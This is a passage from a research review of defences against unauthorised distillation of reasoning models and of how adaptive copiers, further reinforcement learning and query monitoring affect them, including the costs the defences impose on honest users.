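Filtering helped a little, but reweighting helped far more, even though the adaptive student also trained on the low-quality outputs. The result also held when antidistillation sampling used a smaller proxy, with 1.5 billion parameters. After Allouah retuned the strength of the sampling, the passive student scored 40% and the adaptive student scored 52%.

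In the theoretical game, the student chooses among possible answers to the same question, but in the experiment it had only one trace per question, so it compared traces for different questions within each small batch. It may therefore have favoured some problems as well as some answers.

The adaptive student also needs reliable examples of the task in order to score the traces. These were easy to get here because the benchmarks come with worked solutions. Scoring would be harder for someone copying an ability for which they have no such examples.

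### Specifying the imitator

Libon and colleagues argue that claiming a defence works means little unless the defender specifies what the copier can do. They describe a copier by a query budget $Q$, which is the number of times it can call the teacher, a data budget $D$, which is the number of different prompts it has available, and an interface profile $P$. The interface profile covers what the copier can submit besides the prompt, how the provider processes the teacher's response, and whether the copier gets back anything besides text, such as token probabilities.

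Only queries and prompts count towards the budgets. The budgets exclude anything the copier does on their own computers, such as reweighting or cleaning up the text, because the provider can't observe or limit it.

Earlier experiments set both the prompt budget and the query budget to the size of the benchmark and sent each prompt once. The two budgets need not match, because good prompts take work to write, while resending one only uses another query. A copier with more queries than prompts can ask again when an answer is bad. If it has more prompts than queries, it has to choose which prompts to send.

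To show how much these assumptions matter, Libon and colleagues relaxed them step by step when they repeated the GSM8K experiment. They used five strengths of antidistillation sampling, all of which left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

| What the copier does | How the student fares |
|---|---|
| Trains on the traces as they arrive | Loses up to about 40%, falling below its undistilled baseline at the higher strengths |
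| Deletes repetitions | Beats the baseline at all five strengths |
| Also sends at least twice as many queries as prompts | Recovers almost completely at the three lowest strengths |
| Instead gets as many retries as an honest user would need | Recovers almost completely at the higher strengths |
| Also supplies the first word of each response | Gains about five more points, and recovers almost completely at all five strengths with a large query budget |

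Here, complete recovery means matching a student whose teacher was equally accurate but used ordinary temperature sampling.

### Cleaning the text

Antidistillation sampling tends to make the teacher loop, because once it has repeated an odd word, it is more likely to repeat it again. In one trace, the teacher correctly calculates that a man called Larry spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then writes "xD" on line after line. Removing the repetitions leaves a good worked solution with one stray word.

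This explains why Libon and colleagues' cleaning helped the student a lot, while Allouah's filter barely helped. The filter discarded whole traces, including any good reasoning in them, whereas the cleaning removed only the junk. Discarding traces with wrong answers also barely helped Libon and colleagues' student, which fits this explanation.

They tried several other ways of cleaning the text. The best one removed repetitions and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to choose tokens to delete. After that cleaning, the student lost roughly one point of accuracy for each point the teacher lost, much the same ratio as in Allouah's experiment.

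The language model could delete words but not add any, so the useful reasoning must already have been in the traces. Savani and colleagues' shuffled control left open whether the defence taught students bad reasoning or just strange words. This result largely settles that question, and the defence seems to have taught mostly strange words.

The student model could do some of the cleaning itself. When Libon and colleagues had it rephrase the traces, the results were similar at moderate strengths, and the trained student levelled off at about 40% at higher ones. Adding phrases like "hmm" and "wait" helped little. Deleting words to which the student assigned low probability made the results worse, perhaps because a student also assigns low probability to good reasoning it has not yet learned.

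### Asking again

Retries did not help when the query budget equalled the number of prompts, because each retry used a query that could have gone to a new problem. Student accuracy rose steadily as Libon and colleagues increased the budget to four times the number of prompts, though they allowed at most two retries per problem.

They then considered how many queries a fair test should allow. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate also makes honest users ask again. It would be odd to assume that a copier is less persistent than a customer, so Libon and colleagues propose a matched-utility budget:

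$$Q = D\times(\text{average number of attempts an honest user needs for a correct answer})$$

This can be larger than the teacher's accuracy suggests. If every question had a 70% chance of a correct answer, the average would be $1/0.7$, or about 1.4 attempts. Now suppose that the teacher gets four-fifths of the questions right 85% of the time and the rest only 10% of the time. Its accuracy is still 70%, but the average number of attempts is

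$$0.8\times\frac{1}{0.85}+0.2\times\frac{1}{0.1}\approx 2.9$$

Libon and colleagues' estimates are somewhat low because they leave out questions that the teacher failed 16 times in a row. At the strengths the researchers focus on, they left out fewer than one in ten questions.

This budget is appealing because it automatically gives the copier more retries when the defence is stronger, so a provider can't make the traces worse and assume that the copier won't ask for better ones.

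The argument relies on people knowing when an answer is wrong. The copier in this experiment could check answers against GSM8K's answer key, and a programmer can run the code. Someone asking for legal advice or an essay often can't tell if the answer is wrong, so they wouldn't know to retry. A copier collecting such answers would have the same trouble, so the argument is strongest for tasks like the ones in these experiments.

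Retries also stop working if the defence is strong enough. At the highest strengths, well outside the range in the table, a second attempt was usually as bad as the first, and a larger query budget made almost no difference. But at one of those strengths the teacher failed all 16 attempts at a third of these grade-school problems, so it would have few customers.

### Choosing the first word

Some services let users write the beginning of the model's response, which is called prefilling. Libon and colleagues used this to start every response with "First". In the earlier example, antidistillation sampling cut the probability of that word from 60% to 28%, but it can't affect the word if the copier supplies it.

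The effect continued beyond the first word, because a normal opening made the teacher more certain of what followed and the defence less able to change it. The traces therefore contained fewer altered words and more correct answers.

Whether a defence holds can depend on a minor feature of the service, such as prefilling. DeepSeek offers prefilling, while Anthropic dropped it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. A provider using antidistillation sampling could also drop prefilling, though this would inconvenience customers who use it to control the format of their answers.

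### Rewritten and restyled traces

These results all concern defences that change token probabilities. The evidence on defences that rewrite or restyle the trace comes from their own designers.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* tests two countermeasures against its best method: paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training on them, and using a published technique that gives more weight to the most informative steps. Both countermeasures made the student worse.

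The defence may have held because the traces had nothing left to recover. Allouah examined the GSM8K training data that the team released and found that rewriting had cut the median trace from 240 words to 2. Paraphrasing cannot restore working that the rewriter has deleted, so this defence resists adaptation for the same reason that withholding the reasoning would.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* reports a more demanding test of its own steering defence. An older paraphrasing model did not help the student, but the defence was largely undone when Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrote the traces in plain language, with instructions to drop digressions and keep every calculation. Students did particularly well with rewritten traces from the three wordier styles, probably because the extra length left more detail to work with. The researchers list this as a limitation but argue that the defence still raises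 the copier's costs.

The test may exaggerate the weakness a little. The rewriter had 14 billion parameters and the teacher 12 billion, so some of what the students learned may have come from the rewriter, even though it was told not to change the content. A copier with a rewriter as capable as the teacher would also have much less reason to copy the teacher. The result would be more worrying if a rewriter much weaker than the teacher could do the same, and GPT-4o mini's deletions suggest that this might be possible.

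### What defenders can reply

The defences arguably still offer some protection. Antidistillation sampling lowered even the adaptive student's GSM8K score by five points, whereas raising the temperature enough to reduce the teacher's accuracy as much as antidistillation sampling did would hardly have affected the student. Copiers may also be less skilled than the researchers, or may not realise that the traces need cleaning.

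Extra queries also cost money and attract attention. In the campaigns Anthropic described, doubling the queries would have meant paying for and hiding another 16 million exchanges. Libon and colleagues acknowledge that rate limits and monitoring restrict the query budget in practice, though copiers can sometimes get round them.

Providers can also make retries less useful. *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes LADS, a method that links the randomness in a teacher's responses when different accounts send similar prompts. A copier who spreads repeated questions over many accounts should then get less varied responses, while an individual user notices no difference.

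*Antidistillation is Cheap* makes a different argument about cost: a copier who loses an account can open another, but one who receives spoiled traces may keep paying for them and discover the problem only after training a student. This works only if the copier doesn't notice, and pages of "xD" would be obvious. Even with subtler traces, a cautious copier could train on a small sample before buying the rest.

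The arguments about queries are reasonable but cover only part of the evidence. Reweighting and cleaning accounted for much of the recovery, and neither requires extra queries that the provider could detect. No one combined the methods. The student in Allouah's experiment used no cleaning or retries, and Libon and colleagues' student used no reweighting. Javaheri and colleagues add that a copier can continue with reinforcement learning after distillation. The five points that survived in Allouah's experiment are therefore more likely to overestimate the lasting protection than to underestimate it.

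### Defences without an adaptive test

Several of the defences with the best published results have been tested only against passive students. Li and colleagues say that DOGe's changes are hard to reverse-engineer because they are subtle, but they trained their students on the unmodified outputs of the defended model. Allouah points out that neither Li and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested an adaptive student. Both defences are fixed once trained, as nasty teachers were, so a copier would have plenty of time to experiment.

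PART's results with larger datasets support the argument that copiers can't cheaply make up for a defence by collecting more data. But Ding and colleagues did not test a student whose trainer edits PART's traces before training. They found that the traces are easy to recognise, because words such as "hmm" and "wait" fall from 2.9% of the text to 0.4%. They present this as a way to identify models trained on the traces, but a copier could use the same count to detect PART's edits. And since PART deliberately keeps almost all the information, a capable model could probably move the conclusions back to after the reasoning that supports them.

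It is less clear whether newer methods hold up against a student that adapts. Dao and colleagues designed CALA against a copier who trains a student in the standard way on the collected text, so their main results give little evidence about any other kind. Libon and colleagues note that the evaluation of an earlier version of TARS tested whether a copier could recognise the altered traces, not whether they could get round the alteration. TARS deletes sentences, so a copier would have to reconstruct them, which is harder than deleting junk. But most of the calculations remain, and a language model that can solve the problem may be able to guess the missing sentences between them.

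## Does the damage survive further training?

The tests in the previous section ended after the student was trained on the traces. A company building a competitive model would normally go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem repeatedly, a program checks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Javaheri and colleagues point out that DeepSeek developed R1 through three cycles of distillation followed by reinforcement learning. A copier could do the same with traces from someone else's model. As far as they know, every earlier test of a defence, including those run by leading AI companies, had measured the student straight after distillation.

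### What distillation adds

Accuracy gives a model one attempt at each problem. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, averaged over the problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Two models can rank differently on the two measures. Take two invented students and two problems:

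| Training | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Distillation | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The distilled student is less accurate, but it can solve both problems if it tries often enough. This matters because, as *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) notes, the usual form of reinforcement learning makes progress on a problem only when at least one attempt is correct. In eight attempts at problem 2, the distilled student has a 57% chance of getting at least one right, while the other student has no chance.

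Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern in real models, where distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did at high values of $k$. They also found that the two work best together. The table gives the supporting figures, as average percentage accuracy on GSM8K and two sets of MATH problems, Minerva Math and MATH-500.

| Student | Distillation alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
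|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Distilling first added more than six points to the final score for the Llama and Gemma students, but about one point or less for the Qwen students.

Javaheri and colleagues use KL divergence to explain why distillation and reinforcement learning affect the student differently. Distillation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$, where $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution and $p_S$ the student's. They prove that a common form of reinforcement learning in effect minimises the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)$, where $p_T$ is now the distribution of an ideal teacher that strongly favours correct answers. If a teacher uses each of two methods half the time and the student drops one entirely, the first divergence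 is infinite but the second is only 0.69. Distillation therefore pushes the student to keep some probability on everything the teacher does, including methods the student can't yet carry out reliably, while reinforcement learning lets it abandon methods that seldom work.

Researchers disagree about what widens the range of problems a model can solve. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) describes training a student only on the teacher's responses to questions the student could already sometimes answer, then comparing it with one of DeepSeek's distilled models. It concludes that distillation widens the range by adding new knowledge, not new patterns of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning runs can also widen the range. If so, a copier needs a teacher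 less, and any damage from bad traces should be easier to repair.

### Antidistillation sampling after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues tested one perturbation defence, antidistillation sampling. Their main student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and its teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning. They applied the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment at the two lower strengths with a Llama-3.2-3B student and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher.

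The table gives average percentage accuracy on the same three benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low strength | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Middle strength | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
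| High strength | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

The defence lowered the Qwen student's score by three points at the low strength and seven at the middle strength, but these losses disappeared after reinforcement learning. Only the highest strength did lasting harm. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a copier who uses reinforcement learning would benefit about as much from defended traces as from normal ones.

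That is true, but the benefit was close to zero in both cases. Undefended traces left the student only 0.3 points above reinforcement learning alone, so there was almost no gain for the defence to remove. A difference that small is also within the noise, since a Qwen student elsewhere in the paper, with a nearly identical set-up and undefended traces, finished at 41.6%, a point higher.

The best evidence that the defended traces helped comes from Minerva Math. The Qwen student scored 36.9% there with reinforcement learning alone. Training first on undefended traces raised its score to 39.4%, and training first on traces defended at the low and middle strengths raised it to 39.3% and 39.2%. On GSM8K, however, undefended traces lowered its final score from 48.5% to 45.6%.

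Qwen2.5 models may be poor subjects for this test. Javaheri and colleagues found in other experiments that these models ended up the same after reinforcement learning whether or not they had been distilled first. They suggest this is because Qwen2.5 models can improve during reinforcement learning even when the rewards are spurious.

At the highest strength, the student recovered fully on GSM8K, rising from 23.7% to 45.3%, level with the student of the undefended teacher. On MATH-500, it reached only 26.2%, compared with 36.8% for the undefended teacher's student. One would expect this difference if reinforcement learning needs an occasional correct answer, since even a badly trained student will sometimes solve an easy problem. But the teacher had lost 86% of its performance at this strength, so no provider could sell it, and Javaheri and colleagues attribute the lasting harm to how bad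 the teacher was.

### The Llama student did not recover

The Llama results support the opposite conclusion. Distilling from undefended traces raised the final score from 24.3% to 27.9%, while distilling from traces defended at the low strength lowered it to 22.3%, so the copier would have done better to skip distillation. The gap between the two distilled students grew from 1.4 points to 5.6 during reinforcement learning, so a test that stopped after distillation would have understated the defence's effect.

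Javaheri and colleagues accept that the defence can sometimes be effective, but suggest that here, too, the student may just have had a worse teacher. Wrong answers alone seem unlikely to explain the damage. The teacher had lost 10% of its performance, and training the small Qwen student only on traces with correct answers raised its accuracy before reinforcement learning by less than a point. The defended traces were also badly written, which may have mattered more. Unlike Savani and colleagues, they didn't test an undefended teacher of the same accuracy, which would have been a useful control.

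The title *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* fits the paper's Qwen experiment better than its Llama experiment. The Llama experiment is the fairer test because its traces had some training value that a defence could remove. The paper reports no repeated runs for either experiment.

A stronger practical objection is that the defence lowers the teacher's performance. Weaker settings did not harm the Llama student even before reinforcement learning, so the provider had to give up a tenth of the teacher's performance to get any protection. However, Javaheri and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, and the defence harms the teacher less at the 0.6 that Savani and colleagues used.

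### Predicting the final score

Kang and colleagues give independent reasons to distrust a score measured right after distillation. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first by fine-tuning on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. None of the solutions came from a defended teacher. In one set of Llama models, accuracy before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. In another experiment, a Mistral model trained on the shortest solutions improved faster at first than one trained on a random selection, but ended up less accurate.

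Pass@k at a large $k$ and the student's loss on held-out solutions both predicted the final score better. A higher loss predicted smaller gains from reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for antidistillation sampling because the method aims to raise that loss and did raise it in Savani and colleagues' Llama student. However, the loss in Kang and colleagues' experiments rose because the models had trained on the same examples too many times, and damage from defended traces may behave differently.

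Whether the damage survives probably depends on what the student has learned. The cleaning experiments in the previous section suggested that antidistillation sampling mostly teaches students to write strange words. Reinforcement learning should be good at removing this habit, because attempts that turn into repeated junk usually end without a correct answer, so training makes them less likely. It would have much more trouble teaching the student a method it never learned.

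*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, apparently an earlier version of Javaheri and colleagues' paper, argues for testing students at their "reasoning boundary", the problems they can solve given many attempts. This would be a low-compute way to predict whether damage will last, as it needs no reinforcement learning. The later paper plots pass@k (the share of problems solved within k attempts) for students of undefended teachers, but gives only accuracies for students of defended ones.

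### Larger students, other tasks and other defences

Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources to run reinforcement learning on students with more than 3 billion parameters, and they used only maths problems. A larger student can solve more problems to begin with, so it might recover from bad traces more easily. But someone seriously trying to copy a model would also want the student to solve harder problems, where it rarely succeeds without help and the damage might therefore last longer.

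For tasks that can't be checked automatically, the copier can't use this kind of reinforcement learning to repair the student. The copier could instead have another model grade the student's attempts, and Javaheri and colleagues note reports of copiers using a rival's model as the grader. It is unknown whether this would remove the damage.

Some evidence from outside maths suggests that the quality of traces can still matter after reinforcement learning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, using either exact reasoning traces or high-level summaries. The students trained on exact traces were still ahead after fine-tuning and "lightweight" reinforcement learning. However, a longer run might have closed the gap, and the summaries left information out rather than distorting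 it.

Javaheri and colleagues found something similar with a Llama student. Training directly on summaries improved the student at first, but the improvement had disappeared by the end of reinforcement learning. Defences that merge or delete steps might therefore last longer than those that add junk, at least until the copier uses another model to fill in the missing steps.

No one seems to have published a defence designed to survive reinforcement learning. Dao and colleagues published CALA after Javaheri and colleagues' paper, but they still assume a copier who trains only to predict the teacher's text. For poisoned training data more generally, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that whether the effects survive later training varies with the attack and the setting.

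### Defending against batches of queries

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any general defence applied to one response at a time can work. A researcher and a copier who ask for the same proof need the same steps, and nothing in the request distinguishes them. Most of the methods in the earlier sections are limited to working on one response at a time. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, for example, assumes that the defender must alter each response as it goes out, without seeing the rest of the copier's dataset.

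They propose batch-level defences, which would look for sets of related queries that together suggest distillation. Such sets are hard to find. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, and Javaheri and colleagues believe that providers have so far detected campaigns mainly in hindsight. One partial exception is MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic says it caught while the campaign was still running, although the total reached over 13 million exchanges.

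*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a basic version in which the provider converts a batch of incoming queries into embeddings and measures how far the batch is from past batches of queries by ordinary users. If the distance exceeds a threshold set using ordinary traffic, the system flags the whole batch but doesn't identify which queries are suspicious.

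Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested query monitoring against a copier who spreads queries over 50 accounts. The monitor builds a profile of each account's topics and flags groups of accounts that depart from recent traffic in the same way. Khilar hid simulated campaigns in real chatbot logs and tested the final system on 17 weeks of data not used to design it. The monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When the copier padded every account with ordinary questions, the best version still caught 50% to 96%.

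Campaigns that escaped every detector gave a small student at most 42% of the improvement that a detectable campaign did. But that figure describes students after distillation, so Javaheri and colleagues' criticism applies to it too, and reinforcement learning might raise or lower it.

The test was also easier than a real provider's task. The copier controlled between 14% and 50% of the monitored accounts, whereas a copier with 50 accounts among a provider's 100,000 would control 0.05%. When the copier's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was sensitive without raising frequent false alarms. Customers who benchmark a model from several accounts look just like copiers, and a copier who passes on real users' requests may be impossible to detect from the queries. Monitoring worked much better as a supplement to other evidence. When Khilar assumed that the provider had already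 identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, for instance through payment details, the method found nearly all the rest.

Detection of this kind could also make output perturbation more useful. The only perturbation strength that did lasting harm to the Qwen student also made the teacher get most answers wrong. That is unacceptable for a whole service but might be tolerable for a few suspected accounts. But the copier would probably notice, and each false alarm would give a paying customer the degraded model.

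## What do legitimate users lose?

Most experiments so far have used the teacher's accuracy to measure how much a defence harms honest users. Small falls in accuracy are worse than they look, and some of the harm doesn't affect accuracy.

### More wrong answers

When a teacher's accuracy falls from 87% to 82%, its mistakes rise from 128 to 179 per thousand questions, an increase of 40%. Users who recognise a wrong answer will also ask again. The table shows both effects for three antidistillation sampling results on GSM8K, assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success.

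| Teacher accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | Queries needed for 1,000 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% → 89% (Savani and colleagues, low strength) | 100 → 110 | 1,111 → 1,124 |
| 87.2% → 82.1% (Allouah) | 128 → 179 | 1,147 → 1,218 |
| 90% → 70% (Savani and colleagues, student at its baseline) | 100 → 300 | 1,111 → 1,429 |

In the middle row, retries add only about 6% to the number of queries. The real figure is probably higher because a few hard questions can take many attempts, as the earlier retry example showed.

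Mistakes do more harm when the user can't recognise them, or when a job needs several right answers in a row. If a job needs five, the chance of getting them all right falls from 50% to 37%.

Jiang measured the harm to the teacher for several simple defences, though not for antidistillation sampling or DOGe. The measure, called distillation cost, is the share of the teacher's score that the defence removes:

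$$\text{cost} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the defence}}{\text{score without it}}$$

The strongest paraphrase had a cost of 0.117 on the programming benchmark, HumanEval+. The undefended teacher failed only 2 of the 164 problems, while the paraphrased answers failed 21. The paraphraser renamed variables and rearranged the logic, which broke some programs even though it was instructed to keep them correct. The next table converts Jiang's costs into extra failures.

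| Defence | Extra wrong maths answers per 1,000 | Extra failed programs per 1,000 | Fall in chat score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest paraphrase | 62 | 116 | 0.13 |
| Wrong answers in 30% of responses | 184 | 12 | 0.39 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 102 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 32 | 0 | 0.02 |

Planting wrong answers hardly changed the programs' pass rate because many of the programs meant to be wrong still passed the tests. The table leaves out the removal of reasoning because the apparent extraction fault makes its 0.839 drop on maths unreliable. The loss to users from paraphrasing was especially hard to justify, since students trained on the paraphrased text did as well at maths as before.

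### Text that is hard to read

A defended response can be correct and still be unpleasant to read. One of Allouah's sample questions asks how many seats stay empty on a plane with 12 rows of eight if people may use only three-quarters of them. The sample response under antidistillation sampling contains no calculation. The teacher repeats the question with "raid" stuck to the front, writes "raid" several more times, and repeats the question again.

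*Antidistillation is Cheap* gives an example that could mislead a reader more seriously. The teacher correctly works out that a pair of shoes cost $41, then contradicts itself with $57 and starts repeating itself. In an example from DOGe, a sentence about purple flowers switches to Chinese halfway through, then repeats one character endlessly.

The same paper counted such faults in the responses of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher. The figures are percentages of responses.

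| Fault | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Style steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition loops | 10.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Stray or foreign-language tokens | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| No final answer | 19.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Style steering is the paper's own method. The researchers chose what they considered the best available settings for the other two methods. However, they published no count for the undefended teacher, which may also loop occasionally.

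Dao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score the fluency of GSM8K traces from 1 to 100, with instructions to ignore the mathematics and the final answer. These are averages over three runs, at the same four strengths as in the earlier comparison of CALA and antidistillation sampling:

| Strength | Antidistillation sampling, teacher accuracy (%) | Antidistillation sampling, fluency | CALA, teacher accuracy (%) | CALA, fluency |
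|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 89.2 | 96.4 | 89.4 | 97.5 |
| Second | 84.5 | 88.5 | 83.0 | 94.1 |
| Third | 79.1 | 64.5 | 79.9 | 87.5 |
| Highest | 66.3 | 36.6 | 68.2 | 79.3 |

Raising antidistillation sampling from its lowest strength to its third lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10 points and its fluency by 32. At the highest strength, its text scored about as badly as text from an undefended teacher sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which is close to random babble in places. CALA's text degraded much less, although Dao and colleagues sampled it at lower temperatures, which probably helped.

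Fluent text can still be useless as an explanation, so Allouah tested whether a person could check the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated traces from 1 (no checkable reasoning) to 5 (every step is identifiable, relevant and checkable). It was not told which defence had produced each trace, and it was instructed to ignore length and style. The product of experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with a proxy's, received more high ratings than antidistillation sampling on both GSM8K and MATH, and its ratings were much closer to the undefended teacher's.

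To check the model's ratings, Allouah had people rate 30 traces, ten from each kind of teacher, again without telling them which was which. Agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model's ratings differed from the human ones by 0.4 points on average and were slightly higher overall. This agreement is good, but it may be partly due to easy cases, such as telling a clean solution from a page of "raid". Thirty traces are also too few to show whether the model can distinguish a good explanation from a fairly good one.

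Li and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether DOGe's reasoning sounded natural. It rated the reasoning unnatural in 22% of traces on GSM8K, 31% on MATH, 19% on ARC and 28% on CommonsenseQA. They report testing 30 traces from each benchmark, but none of these percentages gives a whole number of traces out of 30, so there must be an error somewhere. They also didn't test the undefended teacher for comparison. DOGe may not be responsible for all the unnatural traces, because the judge's instructions counted needless checking as unnatural, and reasoning models do plenty of that anyway.

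Junk text such as repetition may bother legitimate users more than it does copiers. A copier can write a program to delete repetitions from thousands of traces, as Libon and colleagues did, but someone with one question has to read past them.

### How a right answer can hide a bad response

Dao and colleagues use the term "anti-distillation hacking" for cases where a defended teacher gets the right answer but writes incoherent reasoning. Accuracy scores don't reveal this problem, partly because of answer forcing, in which the evaluator prompts the teacher for a boxed answer after its text has ended. The teacher can often answer correctly even after pages of incoherent text, because it solved the problem before the text became incoherent or because the problem was easy enough to solve without written reasoning.

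Answer forcing makes sense when a model has solved a problem but is cut off before it finishes its response. In Allouah's plane example, the undefended teacher found the right answer, 24, several times. It was still summarising its solution when the text stopped, probably because it had reached the 1,024-token limit. Without answer forcing, it would have scored zero. But the same procedure gives full marks to a defended teacher that would have repeated one word forever, and a real user has no evaluator to force an answer.

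A provider could build answer forcing into its service, but users would still get no usable explanation with the answer. Experiments should therefore report how many responses finish properly without forcing, as well as the accuracy with it. In the Gemma test above, nearly a fifth of the responses under antidistillation sampling contained no final answer.

The trace-rewriting defence is the most extreme case. The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose, but 72% of the rewritten traces that Allouah examined had five words or fewer. Traces that short would satisfy a user who wanted only the number but would not teach a pupil how to solve the problem.

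### Slower responses

Savani and colleagues estimated that antidistillation sampling roughly doubles the computation. This is consistent with the sizes of the models, since a 7-billion-parameter teacher and two copies of a 3-billion-parameter proxy have 13 billion parameters in total, 1.9 times as many as the teacher alone. But when Allouah timed the methods on GSM8K, antidistillation sampling took 2.93 times as long as the undefended teacher, and the product of experts, which needs one copy of the proxy, took 1.64 times as long.

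The table puts these figures beside other teams' measurements. A value of 1 means no slowdown.

| Defence | Source | Time per token | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Allouah, GSM8K | – | 2.93 |
| Antidistillation sampling | Allouah, MATH | – | 3.85 |
| Antidistillation sampling | Dao and colleagues | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling | *Antidistillation is Cheap* | 1.5 | 3.6 |
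| Product of experts | Allouah, GSM8K | – | 1.64 |
| Product of experts | Allouah, MATH | – | 2.33 |
| CALA | Dao and colleagues | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| DOGe | *Antidistillation is Cheap* | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Style steering | *Antidistillation is Cheap* | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The estimate that the time per token doubles is about right, or a little high. Total time increases by more because the defended teacher also writes about twice as much text, some of it repetition. Allouah didn't report the time per token, but longer responses probably explain much of that result too.

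DOGe shows that time per token can be misleading. The defence adds no computation per token, but on 20 GSM8K problems its responses averaged 1,465 tokens, compared with 247 from the undefended teacher. Customers who pay by the token would have paid about six times as much for the same answers. The defence was at a strong setting, and a milder one would presumably cost less.

That average is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that 4.5% of DOGe responses were loops. If the limit was 2,048 tokens, as in the paper's other GSM8K tests, and normal responses kept their usual length, about two-thirds of the 20 responses must have reached the limit. The program that counted loops may have missed other kinds of rambling, or the 20 problems may have been unrepresentative.

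Antidistillation sampling also doesn't run on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models quickly. *Antidistillation is Cheap* reports that the method took almost 25 hours to answer 7,473 GSM8K problems, while style steering took just over two. Much of that gap comes from the slower software, and a provider with good engineers could probably close some of it.

### Everyone, or only the suspects?

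A provider can limit these losses to some users. It can set the strength of antidistillation sampling or CALA to zero for accounts it trusts. Li and colleagues point out that a provider using DOGe can keep the original last layer and swap it back in. Style steering already applies only to accounts that a detector has flagged.

If a provider alters outputs only for accounts that its detector flags, the honest users harmed are those flagged by mistake. There could be many of them, because copiers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to copiers. If its detector catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 900 copiers and 9,990 honest users, so more than nine in ten of the people who get altered text are honest.

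The provider could require stronger evidence before it flags an account. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would affect about 100 of every million honest users. But a stricter detector also misses more copiers, and steering did little harm to student models unless it altered most of their training data. A provider that wants the defence to work therefore has a reason to accept more false alarms.

Heavy users are the legitimate users most likely to be mistaken for copiers, and they also spend the most. *Antidistillation is Cheap* suggests looking for very large numbers of queries in a short time, or for an unusual mix of queries. Many copiers fit that description, but so does a researcher running a benchmark or a company sorting thousands of similar documents.

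The harm is worse because the defence is secret. The paper calls the altered responses a "covert trap". An honest customer can complain if their account is closed by mistake, but may never find out why they are getting worse reasoning. A researcher could unknowingly publish the altered model's benchmark score as the real one, or study odd habits in its reasoning that the defence caused.

Steering also acts on the model's internal activations, so a user's instructions can't easily override it, which the paper presents as an advantage. Someone who asks for plain English could therefore keep getting dense technical prose. Steering usually leaves the answer correct, but not always. In one test at a stronger setting, the steered teacher had to work out what a babysitter paid $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. It rounded the time to 0.83 hours and answered $9.96 instead of $10.

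Nobody seems to have measured how much wrongly flagged users lose overall. *Antidistillation is Cheap* assumes a detector exists and leaves the effect of its false alarms to future work.

### Checking an answer by reading the reasoning

Many people read a trace to decide whether to trust the answer. Dao and colleagues tested how well defended traces support this by grading 100 of them by hand, without knowing which defence had produced each. The traces covered 50 GSM8K problems, each solved once under CALA and once under antidistillation sampling, with both teachers about 79% accurate. A trace passed if its important steps were right, its answer followed from them and it was complete enough to check.

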